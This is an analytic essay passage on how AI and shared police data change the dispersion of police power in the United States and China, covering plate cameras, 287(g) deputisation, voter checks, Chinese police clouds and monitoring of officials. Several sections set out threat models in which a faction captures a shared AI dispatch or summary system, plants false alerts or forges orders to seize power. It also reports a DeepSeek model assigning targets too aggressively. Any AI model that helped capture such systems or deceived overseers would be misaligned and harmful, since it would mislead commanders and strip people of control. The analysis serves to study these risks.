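Many places gave up the cameras altogether. Common Dreams' *'Get the Flock Out'* reported a campaign group's count of 82 contracts cancelled in 28 states between August 2021 and May 2026, nearly half of them in the last five months of that period. The cancellations continued through the summer and autumn. The list in ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* includes St. Paul and Duluth in Minnesota, but also Fort Wayne, Indiana, and several towns in Texas. One of those towns, Pflugerville, suspended its cameras after records showed that more than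 400 agencies had used its system, though it had authorised only 83.

Even so, only a small fraction of Flock's 5,000 police customers canceled, and the network kept growing. Police have good reasons to want the cameras. The deputy chief in Columbus said they had helped in about 60% of the previous year's murder cases.

Switching suppliers may not help. Flock says it is the only major plate-reader company without a Homeland Security contract, so a city that replaces it with a competitor may move its data closer to the federal government. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) notes that ICE was using a system run by Motorola by 2019. ICE can also search commercial databases that combine records from police and private cameras. Tallahassee, Florida, suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola, apparently with this in mind.

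### Networks that were there before AI

The plate cameras are new, but police agencies began pooling information long before they bought AI. A nonprofit network called Nlets lets police across the country look up driving licences and vehicle registrations held by other states. It handled more than 290 million queries for this data in the year before October 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Nearly 20 Democratic states inadvertently share driver data with ICE, lawmakers say* (2025). ICE made about 290,000 of those queries, and Homeland Security Investigations, its criminal investigations branch, made about 600,000.

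State employees neither see nor approve these requests, according to The Daily Beast's *Blue States Accidentally Hand Over Residents’ Data to ICE*. A governor who opposed ICE's operations might therefore have been supplying it with addresses without knowing. Democratic members of Congress wrote to 19 governors to tell them about this. But states can shut off the access, and Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota had at least partly done so by then.

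Fusion centres bring people together as well as records. There are about 80 of these offices, which states and cities set up after the attacks of September 2001 so that local police could share intelligence with federal agencies. State police had stopped two of the hijackers for traffic violations before the attacks, and officials wondered whether better sharing could have exposed the plot. In *Police and National Security* (2009), Waxman saw the scattered structure of American policing as an enormous obstacle to any national effort, and defenders of dispersion value it for that same quality.

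States and cities run the fusion centres, though federal analysts work in many of them. Their record suggests that sharing information doesn't by itself bring agencies under common direction. A Senate investigation in 2012 found that much of their reporting was late, poor or unrelated to terrorism. AI might help by reading reports that analysts never had time for. The centres would then notice more, but they still wouldn't command any police officers.

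### Checking voters' citizenship

In 2025 the administration connected SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Homeland Security system, to Social Security records and let states use it to check whole voter lists. The old Immigration and Naturalization Service had set up the system to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, usually one person at a time. SAVE matches records and doesn't need advanced AI, but it shows how an error in a central system can reach many separate election offices.

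Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE that year, and the system flagged 2,724 people as possible non-citizens, about one in 6,600. The state passed the names to its counties. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people on their list had already shown the state proof of citizenship. Social Security records often cause such mistakes because they may not show that an immigrant later became a citizen.

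A quarter is a high error rate among those flagged, even though the system is right about nearly all voters. So few non-citizens are registered that rare mistakes can make up a large part of the list. Suppose one registered voter in 10,000 is a non-citizen, and the system catches all of them but also wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000. In a state with 10 million registered voters, it would flag about 1,000 non-citizens and 1,000 citizens.

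How much harm this does depends on what local officials do next. In Texas, a voter who gets a letter has 30 days to prove citizenship before the county cancels their registration. Another state could check its own records first and write only to the people it still doubted. If the Justice Department's list of about 20,000 suspected non-citizens in California had been wrong as often as in Travis County, about 5,000 of the people on it would have been citizens.

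### Local officers under federal direction

Federal law lets ICE give a police department's officers immigration powers, which goes further than asking the department for information. Under a 287(g) agreement, ICE trains and supervises the officers for this work, while their city, county or state still employs them. Most agreements now follow the Task Force Model, which lets officers question and arrest people over their immigration status during ordinary patrols. The others cover people already in jail. The federal government dropped the Task Force Model in 2012, after investigators found racial profiling in Arizona and North Carolina, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office.

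At the end of 2024 there were 135 agreements of all kinds. By 13 February 2026 there were 1,412, according to NPR's *Little-used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026). Uno TV's *ICE ya suma 2 mil 510 acuerdos con policías locales* reported that ICE counted 2,510 on 15 September, including 1,778 under the Task Force Model. The total had grown more than eighteenfold in under two years.

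The number of officers matters more than the number of contracts. In *Force Multiplied*, Silveira and Rose (2026) estimate that ICE had deputised about 29,000 state and local officers by October 2026, with a range of 26,000 to 33,000. By their figures, deputised officers outnumber ICE's own 11,600 deportation officers by two and a half to one. Silveira and Rose work for FWD.us, which campaigns for immigration reform and opposes the programme.

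The 29,000 officers make up under 4% of state and local officers. If they all became federal employees, the federal share of the country's officers would rise from 15% to about 18%. Four-fifths of the Task Force agencies serve places with fewer than 50,000 people.

But these officers already make many of the immigration arrests in some states. According to NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026), they made 77% of those in Wyoming in April 2026 and 60% in New Hampshire in June. Oklahoma enrolled every trooper in its highway patrol. Nationally, FWD.us counted more than 47,000 arrests through the programme between January 2025 and August 2026. Homeland Security has claimed 40,000 in Florida alone, presumably by counting joint operations more broadly. News From The States' *Federal funds for local police enforcement accelerated Trump immigration crackdown*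 (2026) reported that immigration arrests reached their highest level of Trump's second term that summer, partly because of these agreements.

Some of the growth is due to money. Silveira and Rose estimate that agencies are eligible for at least $2 billion through the 2026 fiscal year. Most of it is stipends of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer, with further payments for equipment and for meeting arrest targets. A town that deputised five of its ten officers would qualify for $300,000 a year in stipends. Its police chief could still end the agreement, but he would have to justify the lost money to the town council. Atlanta could pull 25 officers out of federal task forces over body cameras because its budget didn't depend on the task forces.

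State law can take the decision away from the chief. Florida and Texas, whose governors have pushed local agencies to sign, accounted for about half of the arrests in the FWD.us count. Illinois and California forbid these agreements, and Maryland banned them in February 2026, ending several that its sheriffs had already signed. Cities and counties get their powers from the state, so a governor and legislature can give a sheriff orders that *Printz* bars the federal government from giving. The number of independent decision-makers on immigration in the United States is therefore closer to 50 than to 18,000.

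The agreements also break with a long tradition. Trevor Gardner, a law professor, argues in *Immigrant Sanctuary as the “Old Normal”* (2019) that for nearly all of American history the federal government avoided even seeming to manage local police. It had never before asked every department to enforce federal immigration law. He thinks custom kept local police separate from the federal government much more than the courts did, since the Supreme Court's ban on commandeering police dates only from *Printz* in 1997. If he is right, policing could become much less dispersed even while *Printz* remains in force.

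None of this gives ICE general command of the officers it deputises. Their extra powers cover immigration, and their own chiefs still assign them, pay them and can dismiss them. If a faction told a sheriff's deputy to arrest a governor, nothing in the agreement with ICE would authorise the arrest. The greater danger is probably that deputised officers would get used to federal instructions and their departments would come to need federal money.

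### Could a small federal force do without them?

Scaling up the Minneapolis operation, with its 3,000 or so agents, gives a rough idea of how many people Washington would need if local police everywhere refused to help. The metropolitan area has about 3.7 million inhabitants and the country about 340 million, so the sum is

3,000 ÷ 3.7 million × 340 million ≈ 276,000 agents.

Much of the operation took place in Minneapolis and St. Paul themselves, which together have only about 740,000 people. Using their population as the base gives a much larger figure.

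| Basis | Officers per 1,000 people | Needed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis metropolitan area | 0.8 | 276,000 |
| Minneapolis and St. Paul only | 4.1 | 1.4 million |
| Quinlivan's figure for difficult occupations | 20 | Nearly 7 million |

Even the lowest estimate is twice the number of federal officers, who total about 134,000 and many of whom couldn't leave their jobs. It is about a third of the number of state and local officers. A force of that size would also have very little control. The agents in Minneapolis enforced one kind of law for a few weeks, while the city's own police answered ordinary emergency calls and dealt with traffic.

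Even if every federal officer in the country were taken off all other duties, AI would have to do just over half of this work. If ICE has the 22,000 people it claims, AI would have to do 92% of the work for them to handle the rest alone, or a little over 80% if the 29,000 deputised officers helped.

AI could plausibly do much of the searching and paperwork. Uno TV's *ICE puede rastrear autos por sus placas para localizar inmigrantes*, citing an investigation by The Atlantic, reported that ICE agents have a phone app that scans a licence plate and connects it to ELITE, a system built by the software company Palantir. Unnamed ICE officials said it could bring together immigration files, addresses, phone numbers, criminal records and some Medicaid data, which agents used to look up separately. Software can also translate interviews, draft reports and sort through video. The system Rozenshtein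 imagines, which would generate an order for every visa overstay, would cut office work further.

The remaining tasks need people on the scene. They have to go to the door, make the arrest, drive the van and guard the prisoner all night. They also have to face the neighbours who come out to film or block the street, which took up much of the agents' attention in Minneapolis. Better software can add to this work, since a system that finds twice as many people creates twice as many arrests to make.

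So today's AI doesn't let a federal force replace local police across the country, but a faction might not need to replace them everywhere. Policing the Washington metropolitan area at the Minneapolis ratio would take only about 5,000 agents, and the government already has that many without AI. Automation would help more afterwards, if the faction wanted to find the few thousand officials, lawyers and organisers most able to resist it. A shared network of licence plate cameras and address records would be very useful for that, even in cities whose police had refused to take part.

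### What states can do, and whether Washington can stop them

States can use their own laws to keep their data from federal agencies. Washington state bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, and Connecticut strictly limits access to license plate records. These laws have not always been followed. Illinois already had its ban in place during the searches recorded in Danville's logs. But because of the ban, state officials had grounds to demand that Flock change its system, and they could use the logs as evidence.

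Logs help only if someone reviews them. When UWCHR asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its Flock audits, the city replied that it had never run any. According to Gestión's *Preocupación por Flock Safety*, Flock's chief executive has said that previously optional safeguards, including an audit tool, will become compulsory for police customers by 1 January 2027. The company also says that federal access is now off by default.

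AI could help the states here. No one in Columbus could read 19.6 million searches, but a program could look for users who search at odd hours, give meaningless reasons or follow the same car for weeks. AI could also compare a federal list of suspected non-citizens with a state's own birth and naturalisation records before a judge rules, or help an attorney general with a small staff answer several federal lawsuits at once. A faction in Washington would have better models and more data, so the states' use of AI might reduce its advantage without eliminating it. But defending a voter list is easier than building a case against everyone on it, and each state knows its own records best.

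The courts may add more limits. In July 2026 the Supreme Court restricted police use of large collections of phone-location data, and *Are Flock cameras next?* (Trau, 2026) reported that the decision had also raised doubts about Flock. Judges could treat plate cameras differently, though, because a camera records a car only when it passes, while a phone reports its position almost continuously.

President Trump has been trying to override state AI laws, which he sees as a burden on American companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states that have them. The order can't repeal state laws, so overriding them still requires an act of Congress or a series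 of court victories.

Even a successful override might leave most police data rules alone. Trump ordered his staff to draft an override bill for Congress, but one that would spare state laws on how state governments buy and use AI. The Supreme Court also held in 2018 that Congress can override state laws by regulating private companies but can't tell a state what laws to pass. Congress could therefore stop Illinois from regulating Flock's product, but it would have much more trouble forcing the Illinois police to buy the product or share what it recorded. Conditions on federal grants are more likely to achieve that, as the growth of 287(g) suggests.

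### Which connections could act everywhere at once

In the earlier model, *c* stood for a shared cause that makes every command comply at the same moment. Most connections between American agencies don't have that effect. Driver records, plate searches and fusion centres help a federal agency locate someone, but the agency still has to find people willing to act.

The exceptions are systems in which a change at the centre prompts local people to act without a fresh decision by their superiors.

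| Connection | What someone at the centre could do | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of wanted licence plates | Set off alerts in many cities for the same car | Officers choose whether to stop it |
| Flock's own software | Send false alerts, or cut off the service, everywhere | Police can work without plate readers |
| 287(g) agreements | Give new directions to about 29,000 officers | Their chiefs can reassign them, and some can withdraw |
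| Federal payments | Cut off thousands of agencies together | Most departments could last for months on local taxes |
| SAVE | Flag the same voters wrongly in every state that uses it | State and county officials decide whom to remove |

The wanted lists come closest to a true shared cause. One of them, called "Immigration Violator", contains only entries made by ICE, and local cameras automatically check passing plates against it. Police get this list through the FBI's national crime database, which departments were using decades before they had AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in June 2026 that entries can be based on ICE's own administrative warrants, which no judge has reviewed. A faction could in principle add its opponents' cars to a list like this and have thousands of cameras checking for them the same day.

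Officers tend to believe these alerts. The ACLU describes police holding a mother and her children at gunpoint because plate cameras had wrongly flagged their car as stolen. A faction can therefore use one false alert to cause an armed stop by officers who would not knowingly help it. A hundred false alerts about well-known politicians would be much harder to disguise, and police chiefs could switch off the list once they understood the scheme.

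The decision that matters most in a seizure of power is whether police forces accept the new rulers' orders. For now, *c* is small for that decision because no common system makes it for them. *c* would grow if departments let one supplier's AI dispatch their officers, or relied on it for advice in an emergency, because a compromised model could then mislead all of them before any chief had reason to doubt it.

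## Does AI make China's chain of command easier to capture or to guard?

China's police already answer to one party leadership, so a shared AI system can't bring them under common direction as it might American departments. But it can change how much the leadership knows about its officers and how many of them it needs. A leader who can see for himself what a county police chief is doing will find disloyal subordinates sooner. But if AI lets him run the police through fewer people, anyone who replaces him or takes over an AI system close to him will also need fewer people.

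The earlier formula for the chance that a plot stays secret, (1 − *r*)ᵏ, shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI monitoring doubles *r*, the chance that each recruit gives the plot away, from 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose also that AI does enough of the plotters' work to cut *k*, the number of recruits, from 20 to five. The chance of secrecy then rises from about 12% to about 33%, despite the better monitoring. Monitoring would have to raise *r* to about 0.34 to bring that chance back to 12%.

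With today's AI, plotters probably still need most of their recruits, so for now the monitoring should matter more, though that could change. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) warns that the party might create new vulnerabilities as it uses AI to try to eliminate old ones.

### What the leader doesn't know

Xi can dismiss any police chief in China, but first he has to learn that something is wrong. News from a county usually reaches him through county, prefecture, provincial and then ministry officials, who all have reasons to leave out whatever makes them look bad. If officials at each of those four levels passed on 70% of the bad news they received, only about 24% would reach the top. The local officials Wuthnow describes, for example, may ask for armed police too late because asking reveals that they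 have lost control. The sociologist Xueguang Zhou, in *The Logic of Governance in China*, describes selective implementation of policy and collusion among local officials as "rampant and resilient".

AI might let Beijing skip some of these levels. Many Chinese neighbourhoods have grid workers, who each watch over a small area and upload reports through an app. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Huawei patent for a neural network that works out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph. A supervisor could use it to check that the worker had visited the place. If the reports also went straight to Beijing, county officials would have less chance to edit them.

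However, local officials can use the same kind of technology to keep Beijing ignorant. A university in Chongqing has designed a system to monitor petitioners, who seek redress for wrongs often committed by local officials. Cameras and microphones in the rooms where they meet officials would alert the police to heightened emotion. The system would rate people as high risk for posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, going a year without steady work or staying at home for a week. Petitions are one way complaints about a county reach higher officials. If county police can identify petitioners early and stop them from travelling, the leadership will hear fewer of these complaints.

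In 2012, people with party ties told reporters that Bo Xilai's officials in Chongqing had tapped a phone call between a visiting official and Hu Jintao, then China's president. These sources were anonymous and spoke after Bo had fallen from power, which makes their account less reliable. If they were right, a provincial leader had used his police surveillance against the head of the party.

An AI system that bypassed every local official would still leave the leader depending on whoever ran it. Today, a provincial secretary who hides a scandal has to worry that the security ministry or the discipline inspectors will report it. If Xi relied on a single AI summary of reports from all three, a person who could alter that summary might deceive him about what any of them had reported.

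### How far the police have joined up their data

The Ministry of Public Security has been trying to connect its bureaus' records for well over a decade. Its best-known project is the Police Cloud. Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) found that the project collected medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records, and linked much of this to people's national identity numbers. Bernot's *Police Cloud* (2024) traces the move to cloud systems to Shandong province in 2013. She finds that these systems began to address the long-standing difficulty of sharing information across levels of government, and that the ministry tried to keep control over the private companies that supplied them.

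The remaining difficulty is largely bureaucratic. Chinese officials complain of "information islands", databases that different offices keep to themselves. Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, studied local platforms that connect these databases and found that they made officials more accountable within the bureaucracy and helped the local state defuse protests. A party secretary who can see the records of every office in his city has more control over it, but Beijing doesn't automatically see those records too. Connecting databases at the city level could therefore strengthen the kind of local boss the party worries about.

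In 2025 the central government issued 44 articles on sharing government data, which took effect that August. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* quotes the Justice Ministry as explaining that the rules were necessary because officials were unwilling to share data, didn't dare to, or didn't know how. The ministry called the barriers between them "systemic problems". Officials have reason to be reluctant, since a bureau that shares its records loses some of its importance and lets outsiders find its mistakes.

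Dual leadership probably makes this worse in the police. The provincial police may ask a city bureau for data, but the local party committee controls the bureau's budget. *Value Co-creation Drives the Development of New-quality Public Security Combat Power*, a Chinese paper, models data sharing as a game between police units and concludes that dual leadership affects whether they cooperate. Its computer simulation shows only that the explanation is coherent. NetAskari (2025), in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, also describes the provincial bureaus as fragmented and their integration as gradual.

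Some cities may be much further along. DW reported that NetAskari had found a demonstration version of a tracking system designed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. It contained real data and showed individuals' movements in detail. This is good evidence of what a supplier could build for one city, but it doesn't establish that the city's police used the system every day or that anyone in Beijing could search it.

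### What the police and the army are buying

Chinese officials and companies make large claims for AI in policing. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of public safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025. Crime can fall for many reasons, so the figure alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June displayed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even his core motivation. The claim about motivation deserves particular suspicion.

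Tenders are better evidence than sales talk because they show what the police are willing to pay for. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times review of more than a dozen procurement documents in 2026. Police are buying cameras with built-in vision and language models, which alert officers when a crowd forms and let them search footage by typing a description, such as "a woman in a red hat". The public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, ordered the upgrade in 2024 after a series of violent attacks. Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that the older network reacted to events and was bad at guessing the intentions of people who weren't already on a watch list.

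The sums are small so far. The Insider's *FT*, another summary of the investigation, gives budgets of roughly 1 million to 10 million yuan per district (about $140,000 to $1.4 million), compared with an estimated 300 billion yuan for the first generation of cameras. Districts are mostly adding AI to equipment they already have. Some of the new systems also process video locally instead of sending it to a central data centre. This saves money, but if these systems send only alerts upwards, Beijing may see less of the original footage than before.

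DeepSeek's AI models have become popular with both the police and the army in China, partly because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of army procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on these models. That isn't many on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Police were testing DeepSeek for combining case files and advising officers at the scene, but they mostly used it to draft documents, and local bureaus still relied heavily on manpower. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* suggests that some local governments' experiments "may be more symbolic than substantive".

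Beijing hasn't ordered every agency to use the same model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the official guidance for government offices, doesn't recommend a particular one. But so many offices choose DeepSeek that they could still come to depend on the same model. Running its own copy protects an office from a supplier who wants to switch the model off or alter it later, but not from a flaw or secret loyalty that was already there when the office downloaded it. Every other office with that model would have the same problem.

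In *Research on the Construction of an Intelligent Agent for Precise Matching*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) from Nanjing Police University and the Changzhou police propose an AI agent that would match incidents with officers and equipment and dispatch them. They argue that dispatchers who rely on experience are slow and allocate officers unevenly. If one such agent served a whole province, whoever controlled it could affect where thousands of officers went, without giving any of them an order that looked strange.

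| Use of AI | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition to control protest | Widely bought, with a measured effect on local unrest up to 2020 |
| Cameras with vision and language models | Bought by districts, with no independent measure of the results |
| DeepSeek in police bureaus | Used for drafting, and in pilots for other work |
| DeepSeek in the army | Requested in dozens of tenders, with some pilots under way |
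| Systems that predict unrest from sensors and reports | Patented by several institutions |
| Automatic dispatch of police officers | Proposed by police researchers |

Chinese censorship now also uses language models. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) investigated this use by testing Chinese models and reading procurement documents and job advertisements. A faction that controlled the centre could use these tools to suppress reports of a divided leadership. In Naunihal Singh's theory, officers need to hear such reports to believe that the outcome is still undecided.

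Cheung and Lau's evidence covers the army and the civilian police, but not the People's Armed Police (PAP). The PAP's purchases matter more than the army's drones because Beijing would probably send the PAP first against a crowd or a rebellious city. Without knowing how far the PAP has automated its command posts or patrols, we can't say whether a faction would need fewer PAP officers than in 2018.

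### What facial recognition did to protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that any of this strengthens the party. It combines 9,267 reported episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. After unrest in a prefecture, the local police bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations the following quarter.

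It was harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, certain kinds of local weather make people in a given prefecture more likely to protest too. The researchers tested whether that weather had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

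Leaving out the other terms in their model, the baseline result is

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI,

where "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, and everything is in standard deviations from the average. For a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the weather's effect is 0.92. For one with a standard deviation more, it is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or about a quarter less. Where the police had stocked up on both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that police use of the technology was responsible.

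The estimate of 0.23 is uncertain, since it is only about twice its standard error. The researchers also say they don't consider AI the main source of China's political stability. But their design is careful, and the result holds under several different sets of controls, so facial recognition probably helped local police contain protests.

This evidence reveals very little about elite plots. Cameras can recognise faces in a crowd protesting in public, but the arrests of October 1976 relied on an invitation to a meeting. The data come from news reports, which would miss any plot the leadership kept quiet. The baseline analysis also excludes contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, so it measures how prefectures control their residents rather than how Beijing controls its generals.

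A smaller finding bears more directly on how many people a ruler needs. In the year after a local police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. An officer at a desk may see only a person's name and photograph, and know less about what will happen to them. But the average prefecture in the data hired only about 59 police a year, so changes in hiring would take a long time to reshape a force of two million.

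### Can AI watch the officials?

The party has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. From 2012, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and party discipline inspectors developed a system called Zero Trust, which searched government databases for signs such as unexplained property or suspicious money transfers. Press reports in 2019 said it had identified misconduct by more than 8,700 officials, but that only about 30 counties and cities had tried it and several had switched it off. The system needed access that local leaders had, and those leaders were among the people it monitored.

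Beijing could avoid that problem by running such a system itself and forcing local offices to supply the data. A faction that grows through promotions is documented in the party's own files. A vice-minister who placed friends in distant provinces, as Sun Lijun is said to have done, might show up in records of promotions, payments and calls long before anyone denounced him. This is the strongest reason to think that AI will help the party guard its hierarchy.

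Disloyalty is much harder to detect than corruption, though. A model can learn to recognize embezzlement from thousands of past cases, but China has had very few known coup plots, and future plotters will know they are being monitored. As a hypothetical example, if five of 5,000 senior officers were plotting, and a system flagged all five but also 1% of the others, it would flag about 55 officers, 50 of them innocent. A leader who investigated them carefully might find the plot, but removing all 55 would give every other officer a reason to fear him, and frightened officers sometimes conspire to protect themselves.

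Corruption charges wouldn't help Xi much in identifying dangerous officers either. If Thomas Christensen is right that the whole senior officer corps has long been corrupt, a very accurate corruption detector would flag nearly every senior officer. Xi could then use the evidence to remove anyone he already distrusted, which would add to his power.

There is little public evidence about AI monitoring of Chinese generals, and the party has good reason to keep any such programme secret. The purges of 2023 to 2026 don't prove that one exists, because leaders were using informants, bank records and confessions to remove generals long before machine learning.

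The people who run the monitoring could also turn on the leaders, as the man in charge of the leaders' guards did in 1976 when he helped to arrest some of them. The administrator of a system that tracked every senior official would know where each of them was and whom they were meeting, and might be able to remove his own name from its reports. The party could reduce this danger by dividing the work between rival agencies, as Pei thinks it has done with its secret police. But the agencies would then have reasons to keep data from each other, which would recreate the information islands the party is trying to abolish.

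### A compromised province and a compromised centre

A 2022 breach shows why it matters whether police systems are local or national. Someone offered for sale what they claimed were the records of a billion Chinese people, taken from a Shanghai police database. In *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, saw the breach as further confirmation that predictive policing in China was in its infancy, with more attention to the quantity of data than to its quality. Shanghai has the rank of a province, so if the claim was even partly true, a single provincial system had exposed people far outside the city, although stealing their records wouldn't give anyone command over police in other provinces.

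If a faction took over a provincial system and could alter what the police there see and which orders they receive, it might hide its own activities or send officers after its rivals. The neighbouring provinces would still have their own systems, and Beijing would still have the PAP, whose units take orders from the CMC. Once the leadership noticed, it could cut off the system, send people it trusted and replace the province's officials, as Hua Guofeng's group did in Shanghai in 1976. But Beijing might notice late if it relied on the compromised system for information about the province.

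A compromised national system would be much worse because the people who normally correct mistakes would use it too. If false information came from the Ministry of Public Security, every provincial bureau might act on it, and each would see the others doing the same. In Singh's terms, that would make a false claim of victory very convincing. The ministry doesn't command the PAP or the army, so the faction would control the police and much of what they knew, but not the troops. If the compromised system belonged to the CMC, false orders could reach both the army and the PAP.

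The fragmentation that Chinese leaders complain about therefore gives them some unplanned protection, because provinces with incompatible software are harder to deceive all at once. As Beijing connects the provinces, it will probably find it easier to catch a disloyal police chief in one of them, but a faction that captures the shared system will also find it easier to mislead the police in all of them. A leader who is confident in his control of the centre might reasonably accept that trade-off, though his colleagues in the leadership have less reason to.

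### Who could countermand an order?

Xi can countermand an order that a faction forges in his name if he finds out in time and can reach the commanders who received it. Better technology can help. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese military researchers who want several safeguards for DeepSeek models, including multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. These should make it harder for an outsider to impersonate the leadership.

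Technical checks on orders would work less well against people close to Xi. The Soviet plotters of 1991 cut off Gorbachev's telephones, and a group that detained Xi might get hold of whatever he uses to prove who he is. Commanders would then receive an order that passed every check. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, could dispute it if the group hadn't detained him too. The other members of the Politburo Standing Committee could also object, but none of them commands troops, and officers would have to decide whether to believe them.

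The commissars and party committees inside army units are another check, because any of them might ask Beijing to confirm a strange order. The delay would give others more time to expose a forgery. Sending the order to machines would make a plotter's task easier, because nobody would hesitate before carrying it out.

If an unlawful order really came from the leader, an officer who doubted it would, like General Xu in 1989, have no outside authority to cite. On paper, China's legislature elects the chairman of the state's military commission and can remove him, but the party decides what the legislature votes on, and the courts answer to the party too.

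Chinese military researchers have started to worry about human control of AI, though mainly for reasons other than a seizure of power. According to Cheung and Lau, the researchers fear that nobody will be able to tell how a model reached a decision, which could weaken human oversight and make it unclear who is responsible for a killing. Cheung and Lau also report that one compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

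These concerns leave open which human should be in control. Control of a machine could rest with the commander on the spot, his commissar, a party committee or Beijing directly, and the choice would matter greatly in a coup. The doctrine that the party commands the gun favours Beijing. Engineers who followed it strictly might build weapons that only the CMC's chairman could stop. Such weapons would satisfy a demand for human control, but they would also remove the people who might refuse him.

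The party could instead adapt its existing practice and require both a commander and a commissar to approve what an armed machine does. A rogue general would then need at least one accomplice, but the chairman could replace either of them until he found two who agreed.
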